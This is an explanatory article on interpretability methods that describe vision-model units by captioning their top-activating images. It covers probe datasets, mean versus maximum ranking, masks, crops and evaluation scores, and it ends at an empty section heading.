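# Describing vision neurons by captioning the images that activate them most

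## Units, top-activating images and descriptions

Neuron description is a technique in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. An image-recognition network computes its output through thousands of small numerical components called neurons. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each neuron responds to. To find out what that is, researchers run a large collection of images through the network, pick out the few that activate the neuron most, and describe what those images share.

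For years, people looked at the images and wrote the text themselves. Newer models have too many components for this. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) extracted 131,072 components from a single layer of one model. So a second model, called the explainer, now usually writes the text, which is called the description.

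### Units and their activation maps

Here, a unit is any component of a vision model that outputs a single number and that someone wants to describe. Most units output that number once for each position in an image, and the resulting grid is the unit's activation map. The units studied in the literature are convolutional channels, transformer neurons and dictionary features.

Convolutional networks, the standard image models of the 2010s, slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces one value per position, and the grid of these values is called a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes the neuron at a single position from the channel that contains it. Most later work does not, and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses "neuron" to mean a channel. Each value depends only on a limited window of the image, called the receptive field, so a high value at some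 position is decent evidence that its cause is nearby.

Vision transformers split the image into patches and pass a vector for each patch through their layers. A neuron in a fully connected layer gives one value per patch, so it also has an activation map. This map is harder to interpret because self-attention mixes information between patches, so the value at one patch can depend on something on the far side of the image.

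Dictionary features exist because many neurons have no single meaning. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and not because of some subtle property that cats and cars share. A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues proposed that meaningful features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions: a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. In the form that Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give, it takes the vector h at one patch and computes

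z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d)),

where the matrix W_e and the vector b_d come from training and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector z has far more entries than h. A second learned matrix turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, with weight λ, penalises the summed size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. The autoencoder approximates each patch's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a dictionary feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation at the patch. Zhang and colleagues use a variant that keeps at most 256 of the 131,072 entries for each of an image's 576 patches.

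All of these units yield an activation map, so the same procedure applies to each. Channels and neurons are part of the network's architecture, and some are polysemantic, so a short phrase may not describe them well. Dictionary features are learned in a second round of training that is meant to give each one a single meaning, so a short description is more likely to fit, but there are many more of them to describe.

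### From an activation map to a handful of pictures

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define the evidence for a description as a set. If f_i(x) is the activation of unit i on input x, the exemplar set of the unit is

E_i = {x ∈ X : f_i(x) > η_i},

that is, every input whose activation exceeds a threshold η_i. Nobody can list this set. For a convolutional unit, X contains every possible image patch the size of the receptive field.

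In practice, researchers replace X with a probe dataset, a fixed collection of images, and keep only the k images that activate the unit most. To rank the images, they reduce each activation map to one number, usually its mean or maximum. Hernandez and colleagues keep 15 images per unit and set the threshold η_i at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. The positions above the threshold form a mask, which marks where in each image the unit was active. These images, or their masked regions, are the unit's exemplars.

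Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a unit in a convolutional scene classifier. They run the probe images through the network, record the unit's activation map for each one, keep the 15 images that activate it most, and mark the active regions. These regions are patches of grass near animals, and grass with no animal nearby does not activate the unit. MILAN, the captioning system they trained to describe such exemplars, outputs "grass around animals".

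That short phrase needs more evidence than it might seem to. The unit is active on the grass, while the animals are partly in the area around the active region, so an explainer shown only the marked patches could easily stop at "grass". The top images can also support only indirectly the finding that plain grass leaves the unit inactive, because every one of them activated it. If the probe dataset has plenty of empty meadows and none reached the top 15, that is a hint, but a direct check requires measuring the unit's activation on those meadows.

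### Why a list of concepts was not enough

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had already automated the labelling of units without free text. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which most images are labelled pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the positions with the top 0.5% of activations and compared the marked area with the labelled area for each of 1,197 concepts. They labelled the unit with the best-matching concept if the overlap exceeded a low threshold.

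Bau and colleagues point out that this method cannot give a good label to a unit that responds to something outside Broden. They tested the labels with human raters on AlexNet, now a historical network. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result in the first layer to Broden having few low-level colours and textures.

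CLIP-Dissect removes the need for pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared vector space, where a picture and a fitting caption are close together. Oikarinen and Weng score every probe image against every entry in a list of concepts, by default 20,000 common English words. They label each unit with the entry whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations. Users can supply a different list, but the method can only choose labels from the list it is given.

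The quality of the labels depends heavily on the list of candidates. This can be measured in the final layer of a classifier, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. For ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close the chosen labels came to the class names on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.53 when the list was the 20,000 common words and 0.97 when it was the class names themselves. Units in the middle of a network have no known correct labels, and nobody knows in advance what to put on the list for them.

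Neither method can describe the grass unit accurately. "Grass" would imply that the unit responds to every lawn, and "animal" names the wrong part of the picture. Hernandez and colleagues also compared MILAN with an extension of Network Dissection that joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not", but none of these operators can express "near". Other units pose the same problem. On their project page, Hernandez and colleagues show a unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer that responds to horizontal lines on the lower boundary of objects. Network Dissection labelled another unit "woven", while MILAN described it as "plaid and checkered patterns". Free text can express a relation, a position or an exception without anyone having to anticipate it.

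### Three ways of writing the description

1. Researchers can collect human descriptions of many units' exemplars and train a captioner on them, as Hernandez and colleagues did for MILAN. For a new unit the captioner proposes descriptions, and the system picks one with high pointwise mutual information, meaning that the exemplars make it much more likely than it would otherwise be.

2. An ordinary image captioner can describe each top image separately, after which a language model summarises what the captions share; Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, built Describe-and-Dissect this way from BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models. The caption-based route remains in use: Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, apply it to simulated neurons of the macaque visual cortex, and *Verifying the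 Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the language model captions of single patches together with the activation on each.

3. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text together, can look at all the exemplars at once and state the common pattern. Zhang and colleagues show such a model the top five images for a dictionary feature, with everything outside the active patches blacked out.

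### Four scores

Free-form descriptions are harder to score than labels from a fixed list, which are easy to mark right or wrong when the answer is known. Two correct descriptions of the same unit can share almost no words, so researchers use less direct measures.

- BERTScore measures how close two texts are in meaning. It matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, using vectors from the language model BERT, and averages the similarities; Hernandez and colleagues use it to compare MILAN's output with human descriptions.
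- CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two CLIP vectors. The pair can be a description and an image, two texts, or two images, so a reported value means little until one knows which.
- Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions of an image, typically the unit's mask and the area that shows the described concept. It divides the area that both regions cover by the area that at least one of them covers, so 1 means identical regions and 0 means no overlap.
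- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random image of the described concept activates the unit more than a random control image does. A perfect description scores 1 and an irrelevant one about 0.5.

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) compute AUROC with concept images that a text-to-image model generates from the description. They checked this measure on output units of ResNet18, another convolutional classifier, where the true labels are known. True labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a newer method, uses the same measure and reports 0.99 for the description "hare" on one unit.

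### What top images leave open

Exemplars show what accompanies high activation in one collection of images, but not what causes it. *Feature Visualization* argues for synthesising images from scratch because, in real photographs, whatever drives a unit is mixed with things that tend to appear beside it. For example, grass near grazing animals is often cropped short, so 15 photographs of pastures could not show whether a unit responds to the animals or to the length of the grass. When an explainer names something that appears beside what the unit responds to, instead of the thing itself, the error is called contextual bias.

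The mask does not always help, especially in transformers. Han, Kim and Kwak traced activations of dictionary features in a CLIP vision transformer back to the image patches that produced them. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but they traced that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when the picture also contained a frowning face. They inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand for cases where the most active patches and the causally important ones were in different places. Such features were scarce before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on the inspectors' judgement, but even as a rough figure it means that the most active patch is a fair guide to most features, though misleading for a sizeable minority in the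 late layers.

Descriptions based on the top-activating images can also miss what a unit does at moderate activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 15 images with the highest activation accounted for 0.258% of a channel's total effect. That is more than eight times their 0.03% share of the images, but nearly all of the effect still comes from images that aren't used to write the description.

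How much this harms the description depends on the unit. One late channel in the same study responds to birds throughout its range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths. A description based on its top images would be too narrow but on the right subject. Another channel responds to snow and skiing at high activation and to dog-like animals at lower activation. Its top images would yield a sensible description of winter sports that left out the dogs. *Curve Detectors*, a close study of a few units in one network, warns of this possibility and recommends looking at how a unit responds to real images in general. A probe dataset makes this possible because it contains images at every level of activation, but the top-k rule keeps only those with the highest activation.

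## Choosing the images: probe dataset, ranking rule and number

Before any captioning starts, researchers select the images for the explainer by deciding what goes into the probe dataset, how to rank its images and how many to keep. Bai and colleagues complain that researchers make these choices differently from paper to paper and mostly without giving reasons, although each choice can change the top images for a unit.

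### What the probe dataset contains

An explainer can only describe the images it receives. If a unit responds to sea urchins and the probe dataset has none, the top images will show the most similar things it contains, perhaps thistles and pincushions, and the explainer will describe those instead. Readers can't tell from the output that sea urchins were missing, because the ranking always produces a top 15.

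Having too few images of a concept causes similar trouble. Bai and colleagues grouped the second-layer units of Tile2Vec, a network that turns aerial photographs into vectors, by their descriptions. None of the groups concerned water or wetlands, which made up only about 0.275% of the aerial images. Bai and colleagues partly blame the dataset. But Tile2Vec also learned from aerial images of this kind, so it may have few units for water. We can't tell from the descriptions alone whether Tile2Vec has few such units or the dataset had too few water images to reveal them.

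Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the dataset matters by using Network Dissection to label the units of a ResNet18 scene classifier twice, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal (both part of Broden). For 123 units, both datasets gave a label above the usual threshold. For about half of these units, the two labels were largely unrelated (60 units according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another was labelled "tent" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal.

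These units may be polysemantic, with each dataset bringing out a different meaning. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units scored above the threshold for both concepts. The number of polysemantic units may be higher, because the check can miss concepts that are rare in a dataset. Network Dissection marks the top 0.5% of positions and requires an IoU of 0.04, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of a dataset's pixels cannot pass, even if the unit marks every one of those pixels. Some concepts are much rarer in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images.

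Network Dissection is also limited to the labels that come with each dataset, and these differ between Pascal and ADE20k. A captioner that writes free text would not have this limit, but the images it describes would still differ. Bedroom images in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show whole rooms. Given the Pascal images, a captioner could easily describe a bedroom unit as "sleeping animals".

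Language models have the same problem. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer suggest a different meaning in each dataset. In one dataset, they suggest song titles. In a second, made up of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they have nothing to do with song titles, and in a collection of books they suggest a third meaning. The paper proposes separating directions that track a concept everywhere from those that track it only within one dataset. The experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues is the nearest equivalent in vision, but it used fixed labels, so it doesn't show how often free-text descriptions would change in the same way.

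Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing with images that resemble the model's training data. They measured the resemblance by retraining only the network's final layer, on probe images, to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched the original on 63.7% of images when the probe images came from Pascal and 75.7% when they came from ADE20k. For a bird classifier whose probe and training images came from the same dataset, the figure was 89.3%.

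### The "fishing" units

In an example from Bai and colleagues, the probe dataset strayed far from the training data. They described the units of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-cover classes such as forest, highway and river. The probe dataset combined EuroSAT with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Broden. In layer 4, the last block of the network, the most common description was "fishing", given to 41.65% of the units, or about 850 of 2,048. When Bai and colleagues removed all of these units, the accuracy for every class stayed the same, averaging 95.26%.

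They conclude that the fishing units are irrelevant to the classification task. That seems right, but it does not explain where the label came from. It probably came from the everyday photographs in ImageNet or Broden, since satellite images do not show people fishing. This is an inference, and the captioner may have made the word up.

The reason so many units would share the label is less clear. The network may have learned units for open water, and photographs of open water often contain boats and anglers. But removing the units should then have lowered accuracy on the river class or the sea and lake class, and neither accuracy changed by as much as 0.01 percentage points.

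Many of these units may never activate, which would better explain both the shared label and the unchanged accuracy. If a unit outputs zero for every image, all the images tie, and the "top" images are whichever ones the sorting returns, possibly the same ones for every such unit. In ImageNet's standard order, the first class is the tench, a freshwater fish often photographed in an angler's hands. This explanation is still a guess, but printing the activation values beside the top images would settle it. That would also be a sensible routine check, since a unit that never activates has no exemplars.

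Bai and colleagues also removed the units described as "pink" or "purple", which made up 29.74% of the layer. Average accuracy fell to 24.33%, and accuracy on six of the ten classes fell to zero. The network's accuracy clearly depends on these units, but this does not show that they respond to pink and purple. Without a comparison that removes the same number of random units, it is also hard to know how much of the fall is specific to them.

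Sometimes the probe dataset should differ from the training data. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to test whether training a classifier on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces stops it from learning to detect faces. They deliberately probed with unblurred images. MILAN found 142 face units across these models, compared with 213 across models trained on ordinary ImageNet, and some of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female or Asian faces. Probing only with blurred faces, to match the training data, would have hidden much of this.

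The right dataset therefore depends on the purpose of the description. Images like the training data show how a unit behaves on the model's usual inputs, and other images show what else can activate it. A mixed dataset blurs this distinction because a single ranking selects the top few images from both kinds together. Researchers could avoid this by ranking each source separately and comparing the descriptions.

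### How large the dataset needs to be

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how the error in a label depends on the number of probe images. Their theory covers methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts. Such a method estimates how well each concept matches the unit from n images, and the estimate differs from the value it would reach with unlimited images of the same kind. If the score is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error for a single concept is at most

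r = √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

If the score is AUROC, the bound also depends on ρ, the fraction of probe images that contain the concept:

r = √( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ).

Dividing δ by the number of concepts on a list makes the bound hold for all of them at once. The label that scores best on the probe images is then at most 2r worse than the best label on the list.

With 50,000 images, a list of 20,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, the bound for accuracy is 0.012. For AUROC it is 0.053 if the concept appears in 5% of images, but 0.37 if it appears in 0.1%. Since even an irrelevant concept has an AUROC of about 0.5, a bound of 0.37 guarantees almost nothing. Actual errors will usually be smaller than the bound, but they also depend on ρ, because 50,000 images contain only 50 examples of a concept with a frequency of 0.1%.

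In Yan and colleagues' simulations, accuracy converges fastest, even for rare concepts, and they suggest switching away from AUROC when a concept is rare. But a precise estimate of accuracy is of little use when the right and wrong concepts score almost the same. In their simulation of a rare concept, the unit is active on 5% of images and the concept is present in 0.1%. The correct concept agrees with the unit on 95.08% of images, while a concept that never appears agrees on 95.00%.

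The theory does not carry over directly to captioning, which has no finite list of descriptions. It also assumes that the probe images are random samples from the kind of data one cares about. More images reduce sampling error, but they cannot fix a mismatch between the probe images and that data, such as between holiday photographs and satellite images.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the probe dataset affects free-text descriptions. They described dictionary features from the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, giving the explainer each feature's top five images from probe datasets of different sizes. Descriptions improved as the dataset grew, but the gains shrank, especially beyond about 15,000 images.

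One plausible reason is that ImageNet, on which Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders, has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. A random 15,000 images would include about 15 from each class, enough to fill the top five for a feature that responds to a single class. A feature for something that appears once in 10,000 images would have only one or two good examples among them, and the rest of its top five would show other things. An average over many features can level off while the rare ones are still improving, so 15,000 is a reasonable size for common concepts in ImageNet-like data but may be far too small for rare ones.

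Researchers also need to run a large probe dataset through the model only once, because they can reuse the recorded activations for every unit. The computation per unit therefore falls as the number of units grows.

Resampling a probe dataset of any size can show whether a label depends on a few particular images. Yan and colleagues draw many random samples from the probe dataset, repeat the labelling on each and report a set of possible concepts for the unit, with a guaranteed probability that the set contains the right one. That guarantee would not extend to free-text descriptions, but resampling could still test them. A standard resample of the same size leaves out each image with a probability of about 37%, so it would drop five or six of a unit's 15 exemplars on average. If the description then changes from "grass around animals" to "fences", the original depended on the particular images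 used. Repeating the labelling is slow, however. Describe-and-Dissect takes about 39 seconds per unit on a single graphics processor, so 100 repetitions would take over an hour for each unit.

### Mean or maximum

The usual summary functions, the mean and the maximum, can rank the same images differently. For example, suppose a unit has a 7×7 activation map. In image A, one cell has the value 10 and the other 48 are zero, while in image B every cell has the value 1. Image A ranks higher by the maximum, and image B ranks higher by the mean.

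| Summary function | Image A: one cell at 10 | Image B: all cells at 1 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 1 | B |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | A |

Ranking by the maximum favours images with a small, intense response, such as to an eye or a wheel, while ranking by the mean favours images in which a moderate response covers a large area, such as fur, gravel or sky. If a unit responds strongly to dog collars and weakly to striped fabric, its exemplars will show dogs under the maximum but may show curtains under the mean.

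The mean's bias against small details grows with the number of positions. If one patch has an activation of 10 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.039 in InternVL3's encoder, which has 256 patches per image, and 0.0024 in Gemma 3's, which has 4,096. In Gemma 3, any image with an activation of 0.0025 in every patch would rank above it. So even when two studies both use the mean, small details are less likely to appear among the exemplars for the model with more patches.

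The mean is clearly the natural choice in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. The network averages each channel of that layer over all positions before classifying the image, so the mean is exactly the number that the rest of the network uses. In earlier layers, neither rule has this justification, because later layers can use where the activation occurs.

MILAN was trained on descriptions written by people who saw images ranked by the maximum. Describe-and-Dissect ranks by the mean, as do Ferrando and colleagues, who note that this is typical for dictionary features. When Bai and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions from several methods, they showed the raters the images with the highest mean, and they acknowledge that the highest maximum would probably have suited MILAN better. MILAN may therefore have scored lower in that study partly because it described a different set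 of images from the one the raters saw.

### How many images to keep

Hernandez and colleagues give the captioner 15 images per unit, Bai and colleagues showed their raters 10, and Ferrando and colleagues give the explainer 5. They seem to have chosen these numbers more by convention and to limit computation than by experiment. In Gemma 3, each image takes up 4,096 tokens, the pieces of input that the model processes, so five images need about 20,000 tokens and 15 need about 61,000. This processing has to be repeated for every unit, unlike the processing of a large probe dataset.

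A small set of images may all share a feature that the unit doesn't respond to. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and 80% of the probe images that activate it strongly also contain an animal. If the exemplars were drawn at random from these images, the probability that all of them contain an animal would be 33% for five images, 11% for ten and 3.5% for 15. Using more images makes it more likely that at least one has no animal and so contradicts the wrong description, that the unit responds to animals.

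Extra images only help if the explainer takes exceptions into account, which depends on the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues ask for an element that appears in all the images, so one picture of an empty lawn counts against "animals". Bai and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 for a label that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between captions. With that prompt, adding images does not remove the bias, because about 80% of them will still contain animals. But the looser wording also stops one bad caption from spoiling the description. This is more useful as k grows, because for a rare concept a larger k brings in images that don't contain it.

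The calculation treats the exemplars as a random draw, but they come from the top of a ranking. If a unit's strongest responses are all to one thing and its weaker responses are to another, going from 5 images to 15 will just add more images of the first. In the ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow at high activation and dogs at lower activation, the dog images rank well below the cutoff for any usual value of k.

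### Images from below the top

By setting ResNet-50's channels to zero, Oikarinen and Weng showed that the top 15 images account for little of a channel's total effect. They also measured larger portions of the ranking. The table gives each portion's share of that effect, with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images ranked by mean activation.

| Images included | First convolution | Layer 4 | All layers |
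|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

In the first convolution, the top 10% of images account for 12% of the effect, barely more than a random 10% would. In layer 4, the top 10% account for 39%. Descriptions based on top images therefore leave out the most in early layers.

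Their alternative, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. An image-text model called SigLIP estimates the probability P(c|x) that concept c is present in image x. The method then looks for a few concepts and weights such that

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

comes as close as possible to the unit's actual activation on the training part of the probe dataset, including images where the activation is low. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another no longer helps enough. For the snow and dog channel, the formula begins with snowmobile, ski and sled, and the full description also covers the dogs.

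To test the formulas, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to predict activations on held-out images. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. This test favors methods that fit the whole range of activations, which MILAN is not designed to do. Even the best formulas were far from complete when Oikarinen and Weng replaced each unit's real activations with the predicted ones. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average and 1 is perfect, Linear Explanations scored 0.073 and the best earlier method scored 0.022. Like Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, Linear Explanations can only use concepts from a list.

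*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead sorts a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, typically five, from lowest to highest. For each cluster, it searches for the logical combination of concepts that has the highest IoU with the positions whose activation falls in that cluster's range. The paper also found that changing the activation threshold makes some categories of label, such as objects or colours, more likely than others. A description based on a single threshold can therefore be partly a product of that threshold.

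*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which reports on the same algorithm, found that the lower ranges affect the network's predictions about as much as the narrow top range does. This agrees with the results of Oikarinen and Weng, and suggests that the lower ranges are worth describing and are not just noise that the network ignores. But some descriptions are less informative than others. In one cluster the labels were mostly combinations of colours and backgrounds, such as "sky or blue", and most units received the same ones, so even a correct label gives little information about a particular unit.

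Length is another problem. Oikarinen and Weng object that five ranges with three concepts each leave the reader with 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways. They also cite Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that people quickly lose the ability to make sense of a unit as they move down from its highest activations. This may be the best argument for the usual practice of captioning only the images that activate a unit most. Those images show a small part of what the unit does, but a short phrase is most likely to fit that part.

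La Rosa and colleagues suggest that captioning methods could start from their ranges. For example, an explainer could write one description for each of five ranges, using a few images from each. This would take about five times as much work per unit, but it would reveal the dogs as well as the snow. It would also make descriptions harder to manipulate. Oikarinen and Weng cite studies showing that someone can alter a network or its inputs to make the top images, and therefore the description, misleading.

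### Ranking by relevance

All the methods so far rank or group images by activation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) instead uses relevance, a score for how much a unit contributed to a particular prediction. Its method, relevance maximisation, selects the images on which the unit's relevance is highest. A unit can be highly active on an image without affecting the prediction, and such an image would rank high by activation but low by relevance. Relevance, like activation, has a value at each position, so the method still needs a summary function. It can rank images by the sum, which gives the same order as the mean, or by the maximum.

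The user can choose which class's prediction to compute relevance for, so one unit can have several sets of exemplars. For the snow and dog channel, ranking by relevance to "snowmobile" should select snow scenes, and ranking by relevance to a dog breed should select dogs, even though dogs activate the channel less. The "fishing" units in the satellite classifier would have little or no relevance to rank by, which would have been a warning sign that a description of their top photographs was unrelated to land cover.

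Relevance has to be computed with respect to a prediction. A classifier makes one for every image, but dictionary features often come from the image encoder of a vision-language model, which has no fixed set of classes, so someone would first have to decide which output to use. The resulting description also covers only what the unit contributes to the chosen predictions. It can miss other things that activate the unit, including the unwanted ones that an audit such as the one with blurred faces is meant to find.

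## Showing where the unit responded: masks, crops and heatmaps

Suppose the top images for a unit all show a dog on a sofa beside a lit lamp. An explainer that receives the whole photographs will probably write "dogs indoors", even if the unit responds to the lamp. The activation map records where in each image the unit was active, which could prevent this mistake, but the map is a grid of numbers and the explainer takes images as input. A mask hides everything outside the active region, a crop cuts the region out as a separate image, and a heatmap colours the region and leaves the rest visible.

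These markings differ mainly in how much of the surroundings they keep. The explainer is likely to describe the unit that responds to grass around animals as "grass" if the marking keeps too little, and as "animals" if it keeps too much.

### Masks

Hernandez and colleagues use a 99th-percentile threshold, so a unit's masks cover 1% of all positions in the probe dataset. Most images have few marked positions or none, while the top images have many.

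Using a fixed percentage tends to make masks too small for common concepts and too large for rare ones. If a unit responds to grass, and grass fills 10% of all positions in the dataset, a mask of the top 1% marks only the tenth of the grass with the highest activation, although the unit responds to the rest as well. If a unit responds to sea urchins, which fill 0.01% of positions, the top 1% contains a hundred times as many positions as the urchins fill, so the mask also includes weak responses to other things, such as the rocks beside them.

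Dictionary features allow a simpler rule, because the autoencoder sets most of their activations to exactly zero. Ferrando and colleagues hide every patch where the feature is inactive. Their autoencoders allow 25 of 8,192 features to be active at each patch, so the average feature is active at about 0.3% of patches. In Gemma 3, that is 12 or 13 of an image's 4,096 patches, though the feature's top images will have more. Hiding only the inactive patches would not work for most channels and neurons, because they are active at far more positions.

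Methods differ in how they present the mask to the explainer. Hernandez and colleagues asked people to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions and warned them that the regions might show several different things. Their system, MILAN, processes the whole image first, then uses the mask to select which visual information reaches the part that writes the text. Zhang and colleagues, like Ferrando and colleagues, black out the inactive patches before giving the image to the explainer.

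Blacking out the surroundings stops the explainer from naming most of what they contain, but it can also make the visible part hard to recognise. Gemma 3's encoder divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. If a feature is active at 50 of them, the explainer receives about 1.2% of the image, possibly as scattered squares. A few squares of brown fur could come from a bear, a coat or a carpet.

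### Crops

Describe-and-Dissect uses BLIP, an image captioner with no separate input for a mask. Bai and colleagues therefore crop the images to the regions where the unit is active and caption the crops as separate images. They call this attention cropping, although it uses the unit's activation map, not a transformer's attention layers.

They first choose a threshold for each activation map with Otsu's method, a standard technique in image processing. It divides the positions into a background group below the threshold λ and a foreground group above it, and picks the λ that gives the largest between-class variance:

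σ_B² = W_b W_f (μ_b − μ_f)².

Here W_b and W_f are the fractions of positions in the background and the foreground, and μ_b and μ_f are their average activations. The squared term favours a threshold that puts the averages far apart. The product W_b W_f is largest when the groups are equal in size, so it penalises a threshold that puts only one or two extreme positions in the foreground.

For example, suppose an activation map has 16 cells, of which twelve have the value 1, one has the value 4 and three have the value 9. The only question is whether the 4 belongs with the 1s or the 9s.

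- With the 4 in the foreground, the averages are 1 and 7.75, and the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 × 6.75² ≈ 8.5.
- With the 4 in the background, the averages are about 1.23 and 9, and the variance is 0.8125 × 0.1875 × 7.77² ≈ 9.2.

The second value is larger, so Otsu's method puts the threshold between 4 and 9 and marks three cells.

Otsu's method sets this threshold from each image alone. Doubling every activation in the map would leave the marked region unchanged, whereas a threshold fixed across the dataset would mark more of the image. The method therefore works well on images where the unit responds more weakly overall. But it also divides maps that are almost uniform, such as a sky unit's map for a photograph of only sky, and the resulting boundary means very little.

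Bai and colleagues then use the image-processing library OpenCV to trace the outline of each region above the threshold, and reduce each outline to a rectangular bounding box. A rectangle fits a face or a wheel closely, but one drawn around a thin diagonal branch would contain mostly background, so a crop can include much of the context that a mask would hide.

Finally, they crop the largest regions, skipping any whose IoU with an earlier crop reaches a limit η, to prevent near-duplicates. The paper gives η as 4, which must be a mistake, because an IoU can't exceed 1. They may have meant 0.4, which two equal squares reach when one is shifted sideways by about 43% of its width. The first version of the paper, *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), gives no number, so anyone reproducing the method would have to look for the value in the released code. The error may have had little effect on the results,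 since the boxes surround separate regions and most of them probably overlap very little.

Bai and colleagues then add the crops to the probe dataset, run them through the network, and select the top images from the originals and crops together. Ranking by mean activation favours the crops, because a wheel that fills 2% of a photograph fills most of a crop.

Running the crops through the network also checks whether they contain everything required to activate the unit, which masks can't do. If a crop leaves out something required, it will activate the unit only weakly and drop out of the ranking. For example, a crop of plain grass should not activate the grass-around-animals unit, so the whole photographs would stay at the top and the explainer would still receive images that include the animals. The check can wrongly reject a crop, because enlarging it to the network's usual input size also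 enlarges its details, and this alone may stop a unit that responds to fine texture from responding.

It is unclear how much cropping improves the descriptions. Bai and colleagues used human ratings to test the last step of their method, which chooses between candidate descriptions, but they support cropping only with selected examples. In one, on the *Describe-and-Dissect* project page, the candidate descriptions of a layer 3 unit lose some irrelevant content when the crops are added. Such examples show that cropping can help, but not how often it improves a description or makes it worse.

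### "Blue" or "aquatic"

Bai and colleagues keep the whole images because some concepts are hard to recognise from a fragment. They criticise FALCON, an earlier labelling method that relies on crops, for missing concepts that involve the whole scene. In one of their examples, the crops for a layer 1 unit suggest only "blue", while the whole images suggest "aquatic". In another, the crops for a layer 3 unit are so small that the captioner is prone to describe things unrelated to the unit. Two whole images make it clearer that the shared subject is "canine".

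"Aquatic" could well be the worse description, although they treat it as the better one. In a ResNet-50, each value in layer 1 depends on a window only 35 pixels wide, in an image usually 224 pixels wide. Such a window can contain ripples on water, but not a recognisable seascape. If the unit responds to anything blue, the whole images may still suggest "aquatic" because many very blue photographs show the sea. Comparing the unit's activation on blue cars and on grey water would help settle this.

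The "canine" example is more convincing because, by the end of layer 3, the receptive field is wider than the whole image, so a unit there can respond to an entire dog. In a convolutional network, the size of the receptive field limits how much context a description can plausibly include. Whole images are most likely to mislead in early layers, where the unit receives much less of the picture than the explainer does.

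### Masks and heatmaps compared

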